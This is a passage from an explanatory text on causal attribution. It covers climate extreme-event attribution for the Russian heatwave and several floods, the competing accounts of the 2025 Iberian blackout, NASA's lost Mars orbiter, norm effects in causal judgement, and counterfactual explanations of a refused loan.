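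Dole and colleagues concluded that warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to the heatwave's size. According to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Dole compared the search for a warming signal in western Russia to listening for a quiet conversation under a noisy fan. But the group conceded that 50 runs were too few to show whether rare extremes had become more common. They also thought the likelihood of such heatwaves in the region might soon begin to rise quickly.

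Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) used a much simpler method in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*. They took July temperatures from Moscow for 1881 to 2009, leaving out 2010 so that the heatwave could not inflate the trend. They drew a smooth curve through the data to represent the slowly changing climate. Then they added random year-to-year variation to the curve 100,000 times and counted how often the last ten years contained a new heat record.

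In an unchanging climate, each of $n$ years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the last one sets a record with probability $1/n$. In a series of 129 years, the expected number of records in the last ten is therefore

$$\frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{121} + \dots + \frac{1}{129} \approx 0.08.$$

With the warming trend, the expected number of records was 0.41, about five times as many. Of every 41 records, 8 would have been expected anyway, so the trend accounts for the other 33, or 80 per cent. In a blog post, *On record-breaking extremes* (2011), Rahmstorf compared this to a loaded die that rolls five times as many sixes as a fair one. If it rolls a six, there is an 80 per cent chance that the loading was responsible. The figure doesn't depend much on the starting year. Skeptical Science's *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming* reports that it was 78 per cent for the century ending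 in 2009, though it was 88 per cent for the century ending in 2010.

In *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou gave two reasons why they found a strong warming trend and Dole's group found none. First, Dole's group had used data adjusted for the extra warmth of cities. For Moscow, NASA's version of this adjustment reduced the warming since 1880 by 1.8 degrees in every month, although the city's extra warmth occurs mostly in winter. Second, the group had fitted a straight line to 130 years of temperatures that rose until about 1940, fell slightly and then rose again from about 1980. Satellite measurements, which don't depend on a thermometer in Moscow, showed that July temperatures over a large area around the city rose by 1.4 degrees between 1979 and 2009.

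The satellite data are good evidence that the region had warmed, but they don't identify the cause. Rahmstorf wrote that his method couldn't identify it either. The method separates a trend from random variation, regardless of whether greenhouse gases, the sun or the growth of a city caused the trend. He relied on other evidence to judge that natural variability alone was very unlikely to explain the warming since 1980.

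### How much hotter, and how much more often

Otto and colleagues argued that the two conclusions were compatible because the groups had asked different questions. Dole's group asked why July was 5 degrees hotter than normal, while Rahmstorf and Coumou asked why the decade had a heat record at all.

To answer both questions with one set of results, Otto's group used a climate model that volunteers ran on their home computers. They compared about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s with about 1,200 of the 2000s. A heatwave like that of 2010 occurred about once in 99 years under the conditions of the 1960s and once in 33 years under those of the 2000s. If $p_0$ is the yearly probability without the warming and $p_1$ the probability with it, the fraction of attributable risk is

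$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{1/99}{1/33} = 1 - \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

So two thirds of the risk in the 2000s came from the change since the 1960s. But in the same simulations, a once-in-33-years July was only about 1 degree hotter than in the 1960s. The real July was more than 5 degrees above average, so warming accounted for less than a fifth of the extra heat. The heatwave's size was therefore mainly natural, as Dole's group had said, even though most of the risk came from warming.

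A small shift can have such a large effect because extreme temperatures are rare. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees, about the figure for Moscow. A July at least 5 degrees above average then occurs about once in 610 years. If the average rises by 1 degree, a July that hot is only 4 degrees above the new average and occurs about once in 107 years, nearly six times as often. A July at least 2 degrees above the old average becomes only 2.3 times as common. The attributable fraction is therefore about 0.82 for the extreme July and 0.57 for the mild one, although the warming is 1 degree in both cases.

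The choice of event therefore affects the answer. Rahmstorf and Coumou counted any new record, so a July a tenth of a degree hotter than the old record of 1938 would have counted as much as the real one. When Otto's group used actual temperatures since 1950, they estimated that a July as hot as 2010's would occur about once in 1,000 years without the trend and once in 250 with it, which gives a fraction of 0.75. Both estimates are very uncertain, since the first could be as low as 250 years and the second as low as 90. The simulations were about 3 degrees too hot for the region, and Otto's group called the results illustrative because they depended on how the group corrected for this.

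Even after the reconciliation, the two studies disagree about whether western Russia had warmed in July. Dole and colleagues believed it had not, in which case there would have been no extra degree and no tripling of the risk. Otto's group had to reject that claim, and they found a statistically significant warming trend in the region since 1950. Dole's group was probably wrong about the trend, though right about the block.

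A third group, James Hansen, Makiko Sato and Reto Ruedy, made a stronger claim in *Perception of climate change* (2012). They wrote that the Moscow heat was "a consequence of global warming" because it would have been extremely unlikely otherwise. That reason is incomplete, because a heatwave can be extremely unlikely without warming and just as unlikely with it, in which case the attributable fraction is zero. Their stronger evidence was that extreme summer heat had spread from much less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface to about 10 per cent of the land. But Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, lists the paper among several that made a statistical error. The error was to measure how unusual later summers were against a short early period, which can make extremes seem to increase more than they did.

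### Almost necessary and far from sufficient

An attributable fraction of 0.67 describes a risk. Does it also tell us whether warming caused the heatwave that actually happened? Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, proposed that climate scientists answer with the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which the discussion of cloud seeding introduced. If warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred, these are

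$$PN = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = 1 - \frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}.$$

The first formula is the same as the fraction of attributable risk. With the simulated figures for Russia, the probability of necessity is 67 per cent and the probability of sufficiency is 2 per cent. The second figure means that if we added the warming to the Julys that had no such heatwave in the cooler climate, only about one in fifty would have one.

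A recent jump in average sea surface temperature is a more extreme example. *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* reports that the jump would have been impossible without human-caused warming, but that even at the current rate of warming, one like it would be expected only about once in 512 years. The probability of necessity is therefore 100 per cent, and the probability of sufficiency is about 0.2 per cent.

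Hannart and colleagues compare such causes to a shot fired in a seemingly deserted place that hits someone a kilometre away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, because the person would have been unharmed without it. It was nowhere near sufficient, because a light gust could have blown the bullet off course. A court would still hold the shooter responsible. A government choosing a policy has more reason to care about sufficiency, because it wants to know whether the policy will bring about the result.

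This distinction answers the common argument that no single event can be blamed on warming because every event has many causes, which is Mill's point about conditions again. Hannart's group replied that this argument counts something as a cause only if it is both necessary and sufficient, and almost nothing is both. The block and the warming could both have been necessary for the Russian heatwave.

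The probabilities also depend on how precisely we describe the event. For the European heatwave of 2003, Hannart's group took illustrative values of one summer in 1,250 without human emissions and one in 125 with them. Warming is then 90 per cent likely to have been necessary for a heatwave in 2003, but only 0.7 per cent likely to have been sufficient. If we ask instead why Europe had at least one such summer in 200 years, the two probabilities of the event are

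$$1 - (1 - 0.0008)^{200} \approx 0.15, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.008)^{200} \approx 0.80.$$

The probability of necessity falls to about 81 per cent, and the probability of sufficiency rises to about 76 per cent. As with tornadoes in Texas, the coarser question has a more complete answer. The second figure is too high, though, because the example assumes that all 200 years were as warm as 2003. Hannart's group acknowledged this and expected a realistic calculation to reduce it considerably.

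The assumption that warming never prevents a heatwave deserves more doubt than it received. It is reasonable if we imagine the same July with one degree added, but in a chaotic atmosphere, a century of emissions would have changed which weather occurred on every later day. Without them, there might have been no block over Russia in July 2010, and there might have been one in 2008 instead. If we treat the weather of that July as a fresh draw from the cooler climate, the chance of no such heatwave is 98 in 99, so the probability of necessity is 99 per cent. The same reasoning gives a similarly high probability for the flap of a butterfly's wings in 1990. The figure of 67 per cent is more useful because its formula gives zero for anything that leaves the odds unchanged, such as the wingbeat. Even without the assumption, 67 per cent is still a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

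### Taking the weather pattern as given

Another approach leaves out the question of how likely the block was. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, recommended taking the weather pattern as given and asking how warming changed its effects. For example, scientists can ask how much extra water a storm carried because the sea was warmer, or how much hotter warming made the air beneath a block. Scientists call this the storyline approach, and they call comparing $p_0$ with $p_1$ the probabilistic or risk-based approach. Shepherd likens a storyline to an accident investigation, in which investigators assess each contributing factor with the others in place.

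Their reason was that climate models are much better at simulating heat and moisture than winds. Models, theory and observations agree that the air is warming and can hold about 7 per cent more water for each degree. They agree far less on how warming changes winds, storm tracks and blocks. These changes are small compared with natural variation, and can differ between two runs of the same model.

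Shepherd showed how the two approaches fit together. Let $E$ be the extreme event and $D$ the weather pattern that led to it. If $E$ can't happen without $D$, then $P(E) = P(E \mid D)\,P(D)$, and the change in risk is

$$\frac{p_1(E)}{p_0(E)} = \frac{p_1(E \mid D)}{p_0(E \mid D)} \times \frac{p_1(D)}{p_0(D)}.$$

Suppose a block forms over Russia in one July in ten, and warming raises the chance of extreme heat during a block from 10 to 30 per cent. If blocks stay equally common, the yearly risk rises from 1 to 3 per cent. If warming makes them half as common, the risk rises only to 1.5 per cent, and if it makes them twice as common, to 6 per cent. A storyline gives the increase from 10 to 30 per cent but leaves open how much warming changes the frequency of blocks.

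Fixing the pattern can also make warming nearly sufficient. If a very specific pattern would bring a certain temperature 5 per cent of the time in the old climate and 95 per cent in the new one, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both about 95 per cent. Shepherd cites a study that argued that the observed winds could not have brought the unusually warm temperatures of Europe's autumn and winter of 2006 to 2007 unless the climate had warmed.

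Most storyline studies measure an event's size rather than its probability. Forecasters simulated Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, with the sea at its usual temperatures instead of the actual ones, which were 1 to 1.5 degrees higher along the coast. The storm's path hardly changed, but the warmer sea gave it 35 per cent more rain. Trenberth and colleagues thought human activity was responsible for only a third to a half of the sea's extra warmth, so it would not account for all of the extra rain.

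The main objection is that a method that considers only heat and moisture could overstate the human part, since warming nearly always increases both. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) discusses the 2013 floods in Germany, a case that critics of storylines have used. Based on the extra moisture alone, warming should have made rainfall expected once in 200 years likely once in 120, an attributable fraction of 0.4. But when researchers simulated the whole atmosphere, the risk did not change. The first ratio in Shepherd's equation was about 1.67, so the second must have been about 0.6 to cancel it, which means that the weather pattern had become 40 per cent less likely.

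García-Portela and Maraun reply that changes in the winds can just as well make an event more severe, in which case a storyline understates the effect of warming. They cite studies that found this too. They also argue that the probabilistic approach can overstate the human part. If some models show heavy rain increasing in a region, some show no change and some a decrease, researchers who happen to use only the first group will overstate the effect of warming, even though they have simulated everything.

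The reply refutes the claim that storylines must overstate the human contribution, but acknowledges that it does not show whether they tend to overstate it. A storyline of the German floods would have misled only someone who forgot its condition. Warming can make a particular storm wetter without making such floods more likely.

### Heavy rain in Colorado and Texas

Both statements appeared in a dispute over the floods around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. Martin Hoerling, who had studied the Russian heatwave with Dole, and other researchers used a climate model to estimate how often such heavy rain would fall over five days in September. They found that climate change had probably made such rain less likely, and a local newspaper ran a headline saying that climate change was not to blame.

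Trenberth and colleagues started from the weather pattern instead. The sea west of Mexico was more than 1 degree warmer than usual, and an unusual arrangement of winds carried moist air from there to Colorado, where Denver had its highest September water vapour since measurements began in 1956. They argued that the very warm sea and the record moisture probably would not have occurred without climate change. They also criticised the other group's model as too coarse to reproduce such a flow of moisture, which is a serious problem for estimating how often one occurs. But they accepted that the winds were rare and that climate change had no discernible effect on them, and in their own data this part of the sea had been as warm before. Warming probably did contribute to the moisture, but we can't estimate from this how much less rain would have fallen without warming.

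The Texas flood of July 2025 shows why extra moisture does not always predict extra rain. In the simplest storyline, rain increases in step with the water that air can hold, and one degree of warming would account for about 0.85 inches of the storm's 13. But in Vizy and Cook's simulations of the storm, the unusually warm Gulf of Mexico reduced the rain. The simulations changed only the Gulf's temperature, so they do not estimate the effect of global warming as a whole.

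A probabilistic study of the same flood would have to estimate how often that much rain falls on the Hill Country with and without warming. Its model would need enough detail to produce the small rotating circulation that concentrated the rain, and enough simulated years to count an event that might occur once in centuries. More detail makes each year slower to simulate. Researchers can make this easier by averaging over a larger area, but they are then studying a different event from the one that flooded the camps and towns along the river.

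These problems make attribution much less certain for heavy rain than for heat. Shepherd notes that projected temperature changes are robust over all land areas, but in many populated regions the projected change in average rainfall is either small compared with natural variation or differs between models. García-Portela and Maraun report that models still disagreed in 2023 about whether some wind and rainfall patterns in Europe would strengthen or weaken.

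Researchers now try not to rely on a single model or method. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies extreme events soon after they happen, asks for at least two suitable models and preferably more. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) recommends combining model experiments with statistical tests of whether human influence helps to predict the observed changes. These tests are quick and need only observations, and researchers can be more confident when the two methods agree. For most heatwaves on land, researchers can confidently say that warming made them hotter and more frequent. For a flood, they can often be confident only that the air could hold more water, and cannot say whether such floods have become more common there.

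## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: the search for a root cause

A blackout ought to be easier to explain than a heatwave or a flood, because engineers built the power grid, know how each part should work and record its voltages many times a second. Investigators often look for a blackout's root cause, meaning the factor that is said to lie behind it and whose removal would have prevented it.

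At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The panel concluded that there was no single root cause. By then the Spanish government, the grid operator and the power companies had each given an account that emphasised a different cause.

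### Why a grid's voltage rises

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage that was too high, whereas most voltage collapses begin with one that is too low. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), high voltage had never before caused a major blackout. The explanation involves reactive power. The current in a European grid completes 50 cycles a second. Twice in each cycle, the coils in motors and other equipment store energy in a magnetic field and return it, and capacitors store and return energy at the opposite moments. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth movement of energy, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

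A transmission line does both. If $V$ is its voltage and $I$ the current through it, the reactive power it adds to the grid is roughly

$$Q = bV^2 - xI^2,$$

where $b$ and $x$ are constants for that line. The voltage changes little, so the first term is nearly fixed, while the second grows with the current. A busy line therefore absorbs more than it produces, and a nearly idle one produces more than it absorbs. When less power flows through a grid, its voltage tends to rise.

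Reactive power can't travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so something nearby has to absorb any excess. Gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants can do this automatically, absorbing more as the voltage rises. Grid operators can also switch on large coils called shunt reactors, which Spain's operator did by hand. Wind and solar plants can also help, but under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant at one such setting absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts (MW), the grid loses about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption, and its voltage rises.

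Plants also have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high for their equipment. A disconnected plant absorbs no reactive power, and the lines that carried its output now carry less. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants, some of which may then disconnect too.

### Half an hour of oscillations and 84 seconds of collapse

The trouble began at 12:03, when voltage and power across Iberia swung up and down about every 1.6 seconds for some five minutes. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, traced the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in its controls (*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about every five seconds for three minutes.

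Operators know how to calm such oscillations. They reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France by 1,300 MW in total and to Portugal by 545 MW, and fixed the power sent through a direct-current link to France. They also switched off some reactors, because the oscillations had pulled voltages down. The oscillations stopped, but the extra lines, the smaller flows and the missing reactors all tended to raise the voltage. At 12:32 it was still within its limits. Combining the panel's times with Bialek's account gives this sequence:

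| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones lose 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of wind and solar power with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW. |
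| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems start cutting off customers. |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The link to Morocco disconnects, followed by the alternating-current lines to France. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses. |

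The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage nearby rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts (kV), and the next plants failed 19 seconds later. The emergency system, designed for power shortages, then cut off customers, which reduced demand and raised the voltage further.

### A tree with many roots

The panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), includes what it calls a root cause tree. These are its main factors:

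- Spain let its 400 kV grid run as high as 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. This left little or no margin below the voltage at which plants may disconnect.
- Some conventional plants did not reliably absorb the reactive power that the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for this.
- Renewable plants did not respond to the voltage at all.
- Only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was on at 12:32, and staff could not switch on the rest by hand in time.
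- The measures against the oscillations had left the lines less busy.
- Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.
- Rooftop panels switched off, and some larger plants changed their output very abruptly.

The briefing attributes the blackout to a combination of several key factors, "not a single root cause". Euronews (2026) reported that Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called it a "perfect storm". According to Power Magazine, none of the factors would have brought down the grid alone.

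That last claim is about sufficiency, and removing one factor could still have prevented the blackout, as with the forest fire that needed both matches. The panel's own simulations support this reading, because they indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The simulated grid still fell out of step with Europe when it had much more inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. Bialek reports that leaving all the customers connected would not have saved the grid either.

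Portugal provides the kind of comparison that Lipton's rule requires. It was just as sunny and had the same oscillations, but no Portuguese plant disconnected before 12:33:18. Portuguese wind and solar plants larger than 1 MW help control the voltage, the upper voltage limit is lower than in Spain, and the Spanish energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that Portugal's conventional plants had controlled voltage as expected, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The comparison therefore gives a short answer, though one with at least three parts, to why the collapse began in Spain and not in Portugal.

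### Three accounts and what each compares

The Spanish government, the grid operator and the power companies begin their accounts at different times. The timeline in the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) begins in the days before the blackout. According to pv magazine, Aagesen said there was instability from nine in the morning on the day itself. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* summarises the three main elements the government named: too little capacity to control voltage, the oscillations, and apparently improper disconnections of power plants. The government criticised both the operator's planning and the plants' performance.

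This account mostly compares 28 April with a normal day. Several of the panel's factors don't explain the difference, because Spain had manually switched reactors, a high voltage limit and unresponsive solar plants every day that month. The size of the oscillations, the response to them and the small number of plants controlling voltage were unusual. That number was the lowest of 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for.

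Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, starts its account at noon because it found nothing significant before then. It compares the blackout with a day on which every plant followed the rules. It says it had scheduled enough plants, and in Reuters' *Spain's grid operator blames power plants for blackout, disputes miscalculation*, its operations chief, Concha Sánchez, says there would have been no blackout if conventional plants had done their job. Red Eléctrica also says that the first solar and wind plants to disconnect should not have done so, because the voltage on the main grid was still below 435 kV.

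The operator's report lists 18 circumstances and counts twelve of them as separate failures. Most of the twelve were disconnections during the cascade, and each one made the next more likely. Counting them separately is misleading because it makes the blackout look like extraordinary bad luck, beyond the single failure that grids should survive under the N-1 engineering standard. The power companies' consultants made a similar objection in *Análisis de los acontecimientos que condujeron al cero eléctrico* (García, Riera and colleagues, 2025). They thought it unlikely that dozens of plants with different owners and technologies had all failed within 20 seconds without a common cause.

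For the companies, that common cause was the operator's planning. A gas plant in the south became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it. Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes an updated study from August, which estimated that the grid had 3,300 MVAr of spare capacity to absorb reactive power, compared with an average of 5,800 that year. Reconnecting lines to stop the oscillations used up about 2,400 of it. After the blackout the operator kept about ten more plants running, and García and colleagues found that voltage fluctuations fell by 37 to 52 per cent. Comparing the day with one that the operator had planned correctly, the companies concluded that doing the same on the morning of 28 April could have prevented the blackout.

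All three accounts could be right. Suppose the grid needs 900 units of absorption to keep the voltage down, 200 of them because of the measures against the oscillations. Ten plants should absorb 100 units each but manage only 75, so the total is 750 and the grid collapses. If all ten had obeyed the rules, they would have absorbed 1,000 units. If the operator had scheduled three more equally poor plants, the total would have been 975. Without the oscillations, 700 units would have been enough. Any one of these changes would have saved the grid, so the plants' poor performance, the operator's scheduling and the oscillations are each a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The accounts contradict one another only if someone adds that the other causes made no difference.

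Some of the facts are also disputed. García and colleagues conceded that they needed detailed simulations to reach firm conclusions, and that only the operator had the data. It is also hard to tell which plants disconnected wrongly. At the first Badajoz substation, the voltage measured 435.4 kV at disconnection, just above the limit, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the loss of the plants may already have affected the reading. Bialek reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected.

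More evidence did little to resolve the parties' disagreement. When the panel published its reconstruction of the events in October 2025, the minister said the reconstruction agreed fully with the government's findings, and the operator's parent company said it confirmed the company's own sequence of events. On the first anniversary of the blackout, Red Eléctrica was still denying any breach of its duties, according to apd.cat's *Red Eléctrica denies failures in the blackout* (2026).

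### The case against root causes

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a root cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, small faults that would be harmless separately will eventually combine, and correcting the latest set leaves the system as prone to accidents as before.

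The blackout fits much of this description. A remedy for oscillations raised the voltage, and a remedy for power shortages raised it further. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. But "inevitable" is too strong here. The panel said its proposed remedies were already technically feasible, and some of them, such as automatic reactors, would loosen the coupling that Perrow thought made accidents unavoidable.

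Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, went further in his short paper *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), writing that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many defences, so a disaster needs several faults at once, each necessary and sufficient only together. These systems also always contain faults, which people work around on most days. Cook thought that naming a root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific. Spain's grid had high-voltage episodes on 16, 22 and 24 April without collapsing, and any investigation that starts from the blackout risks treating ordinary weaknesses as obvious warnings.

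Cook's point about sufficiency is correct, but it proves less than he claimed. The reply Hannart's group made about heatwaves applies here too, since almost no cause is sufficient by itself. If a root cause is anything whose removal would have prevented the failure, then a failure in a complex system often has several, and it is a mistake to call one of them *the* root cause without saying why.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected to treating accidents as chains of events, because an investigator can always follow the chain further back and has to stop somewhere. In the blackout, an investigator could stop at any of several points. The Granada transformer disconnected because the voltage on its lower-voltage side was too high. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's settings still suited the earlier low voltages, which the oscillations had caused. The first oscillation seems to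 have come from a solar plant's controls, whose behavior must have a cause too.

Leveson's alternative, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a control problem. An analyst first states what must never happen, such as the voltage at a plant rising high enough to disconnect it. The analyst then asks which people and devices should prevent this, what instructions and information pass between them, and why their control was inadequate. A controller can fail to act, act too late, or act on a mistaken picture of the system. In Spain, the shunt reactors acted too late. The operator had a mistaken picture because it could not observe rooftop panels and, by its own account (Red Eléctrica, 2025), planned each day on the assumption that every plant would comply with the rules.

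This approach finds problems that a list of disconnections leaves out. As García and colleagues point out, Red Eléctrica wrote in 2023 that it lacked sufficient tools to prevent very high voltages. It had also asked for new rules on voltage control, which were still awaiting approval in April 2025. Bialek thinks the underlying cause was institutional, because Spain had focused more on adding renewable energy than on changing how it ran the grid. Engineers can use Leveson's method to decide what to redesign, but its longer answer offers little help to a citizen who wants a one-sentence explanation of the blackout.

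### A spacecraft and the wrong units

Some failures do have one dominant fault. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on arrival at Mars. Ground software had calculated the push from the craft's small thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each push by that factor. The errors added up over nine months. The craft passed about 57 kilometres above the surface instead of the planned 226, and it could not have survived much below 80.

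NASA's investigation board called the wrong units the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators and inadequate testing. The ranking makes sense because with the right units, the craft would have arrived far above the danger zone even with a small team and poor tests. The contributing causes mattered only because they let the error through. The wrong units were like the large factor on the farm. The shortcomings of the Spanish grid don't depend on one another in this way. Poor voltage control by conventional plants and the unresponsiveness of renewable ones each directly reduced the same margin.

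Edward Weiler, then NASA's head of space science, said that the problem was the failure of NASA's checks to detect the error, not the error itself. He was comparing the mission with one on which people make the usual mistakes and someone notices. An engineer who compares it with a mission whose software met its specification will name the units as the cause. The physical facts of this case were very simple, but people still had to choose what to treat as normal before they could name a cause.

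### Why people pick the rule-breaker

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described this choice in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that people call something a cause when it is abnormal, or when it is a deliberate human act, and treat everything else as background conditions. Oxygen is a background condition of most fires, but if it leaks into a factory process that is meant to exclude it and a fire starts, people will say the oxygen caused the fire. What counts as abnormal can depend on what usually happens or on what ought to happen. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, people blame the gardener, although the flowers would also have lived if a passer-by had watered them.

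Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the effect of rules in an experiment published in 2008. They told 18 students about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem (2.2 on average) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). Yet the receptionist would have had a pen if either had left theirs. The students' ratings followed the rule, since nothing else in the story favoured one over the other.

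The sample was only eighteen students from one class, but later experiments have found similar effects. Researchers disagree about what these effects mean. The students may have understood "caused the problem" as "is to blame for the problem", and so made a moral judgement rather than a causal one. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) challenged this explanation with a story about a doctor who breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, which then cures the patient. A pharmacist's approval was just as necessary, but people rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery, even though there was no bad outcome to blame anyone for. Some psychologists reply that people may be judging who is accountable for a result, good or bad, and the wording of the question does seem to matter.

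Hitchcock and Knobe thought this habit was useful. When people ask how things could have gone differently, they imagine replacing something abnormal with something normal, and this often points to a sensible change. For example, reminding professors to buy their own pens is a better policy than stopping assistants from using pens meant for assistants. On this view, causal selection tracks something real because it picks, from the factors on which the outcome depended, one that people have reason to change, but it doesn't measure how much each factor contributed.

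The parties to the blackout have strong reasons to argue about who broke the rules. In experiments by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015), people rated one person's action as less of a cause when another person's contribution broke a norm. A company that can show that the operator planned badly may therefore seem less of a cause itself, even though this changes nothing about how its plants behaved. In April 2026, Spain's markets regulator opened cases against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and Bialek reported in August that the results were not yet known. A ruling could establish who broke the law but leave open whether obeying it would have kept the grid running.

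Looking for broken norms is also a poor way to select causes when the norm itself is the problem. Under the official scale for grid incidents, a high voltage counts only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, so it did not qualify as a voltage violation. Similarly, solar plants that kept their absorption in proportion to their output were following Spanish rules. Anyone looking for a rule-breaker would pass over them, although the fixed proportion helped raise the voltage and Portugal already had a better rule. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

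## A refused loan: what can be said when the whole formula is known

A bank that uses a formula to decide on loans can change any input, run the formula again and see whether the decision changes, whereas nobody can rerun the morning of the Iberian blackout with more power plants switched on, except in a simulation. In Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017), the computer scientist Anupam Datta describes how his group at Carnegie Mellon University used this method to look for discrimination. They change only an applicant's race, keep her debts and income the same, and run the decision again. If the result changes, race made a difference. If it's still hard to say why the bank refused someone, the reason can't be ignorance of what the formula would have done with different inputs.

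### Two missing items

Datta imagines a lender that lends to anyone who meets two of three criteria: having a credit score above 600, owning a car, and having fully repaid a home loan. Alice has a score of 730 but no car and no home loan, so the lender refuses her. She wants to know which unmet criterion was the main reason.

Alice would have got the loan with either a car or a repaid home loan. The lack of each was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, with a degree of responsibility of 1, and neither can be *the* reason because the other was equally responsible. The case resembles the forest fire that needed both matches, since the refusal required that she lack both.

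The Shapley value, which divided the rain between dampness and lift, divides the refusal equally between the two things Alice lacks, a car and a home loan. The calculation starts with an applicant who meets all three criteria and removes those two items one at a time. If the car is removed first, the application is still approved, and the refusal comes when the home loan is removed. In the opposite order, the refusal comes when the car is removed. Averaging the two orders gives each missing item half of the refusal and the credit score none.

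Datta himself says the lender refused Alice because she had no car. He compares the criteria to three judges who decide by majority. One usually votes for the applicant, because many people have a good enough score. Another almost always votes against, because very few people have paid off a home. The third criterion, owning a car, therefore decides the outcome.

This is also a Shapley calculation, but it compares Alice with a randomly chosen applicant. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants have the score, 50 per cent own a car and 10 per cent have repaid a home loan, all independently. A random applicant then has a 45 per cent chance of getting credit, while Alice has none. Of those 45 percentage points, the missing car accounts for 43 and the missing home loan for 7, while her good credit score offsets 5. The missing home loan counts for little because most other applicants haven't repaid one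 either.

The equal split and Datta's answer are both right, and they differ only in whom they compare Alice with. Neither implies that she needs a car more than a repaid home loan, because having either one would have been enough to get the new loan.

### The nearest applicant who would get the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, without describing how the formula works. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which changed inputs would have done so, and the usual aim is to find the smallest change. If $x$ is the applicant's list of inputs, $f$ the formula that turns a list into a score, $t$ the pass mark and $d$ a measure of distance between two lists, the explanation is

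$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t.$$

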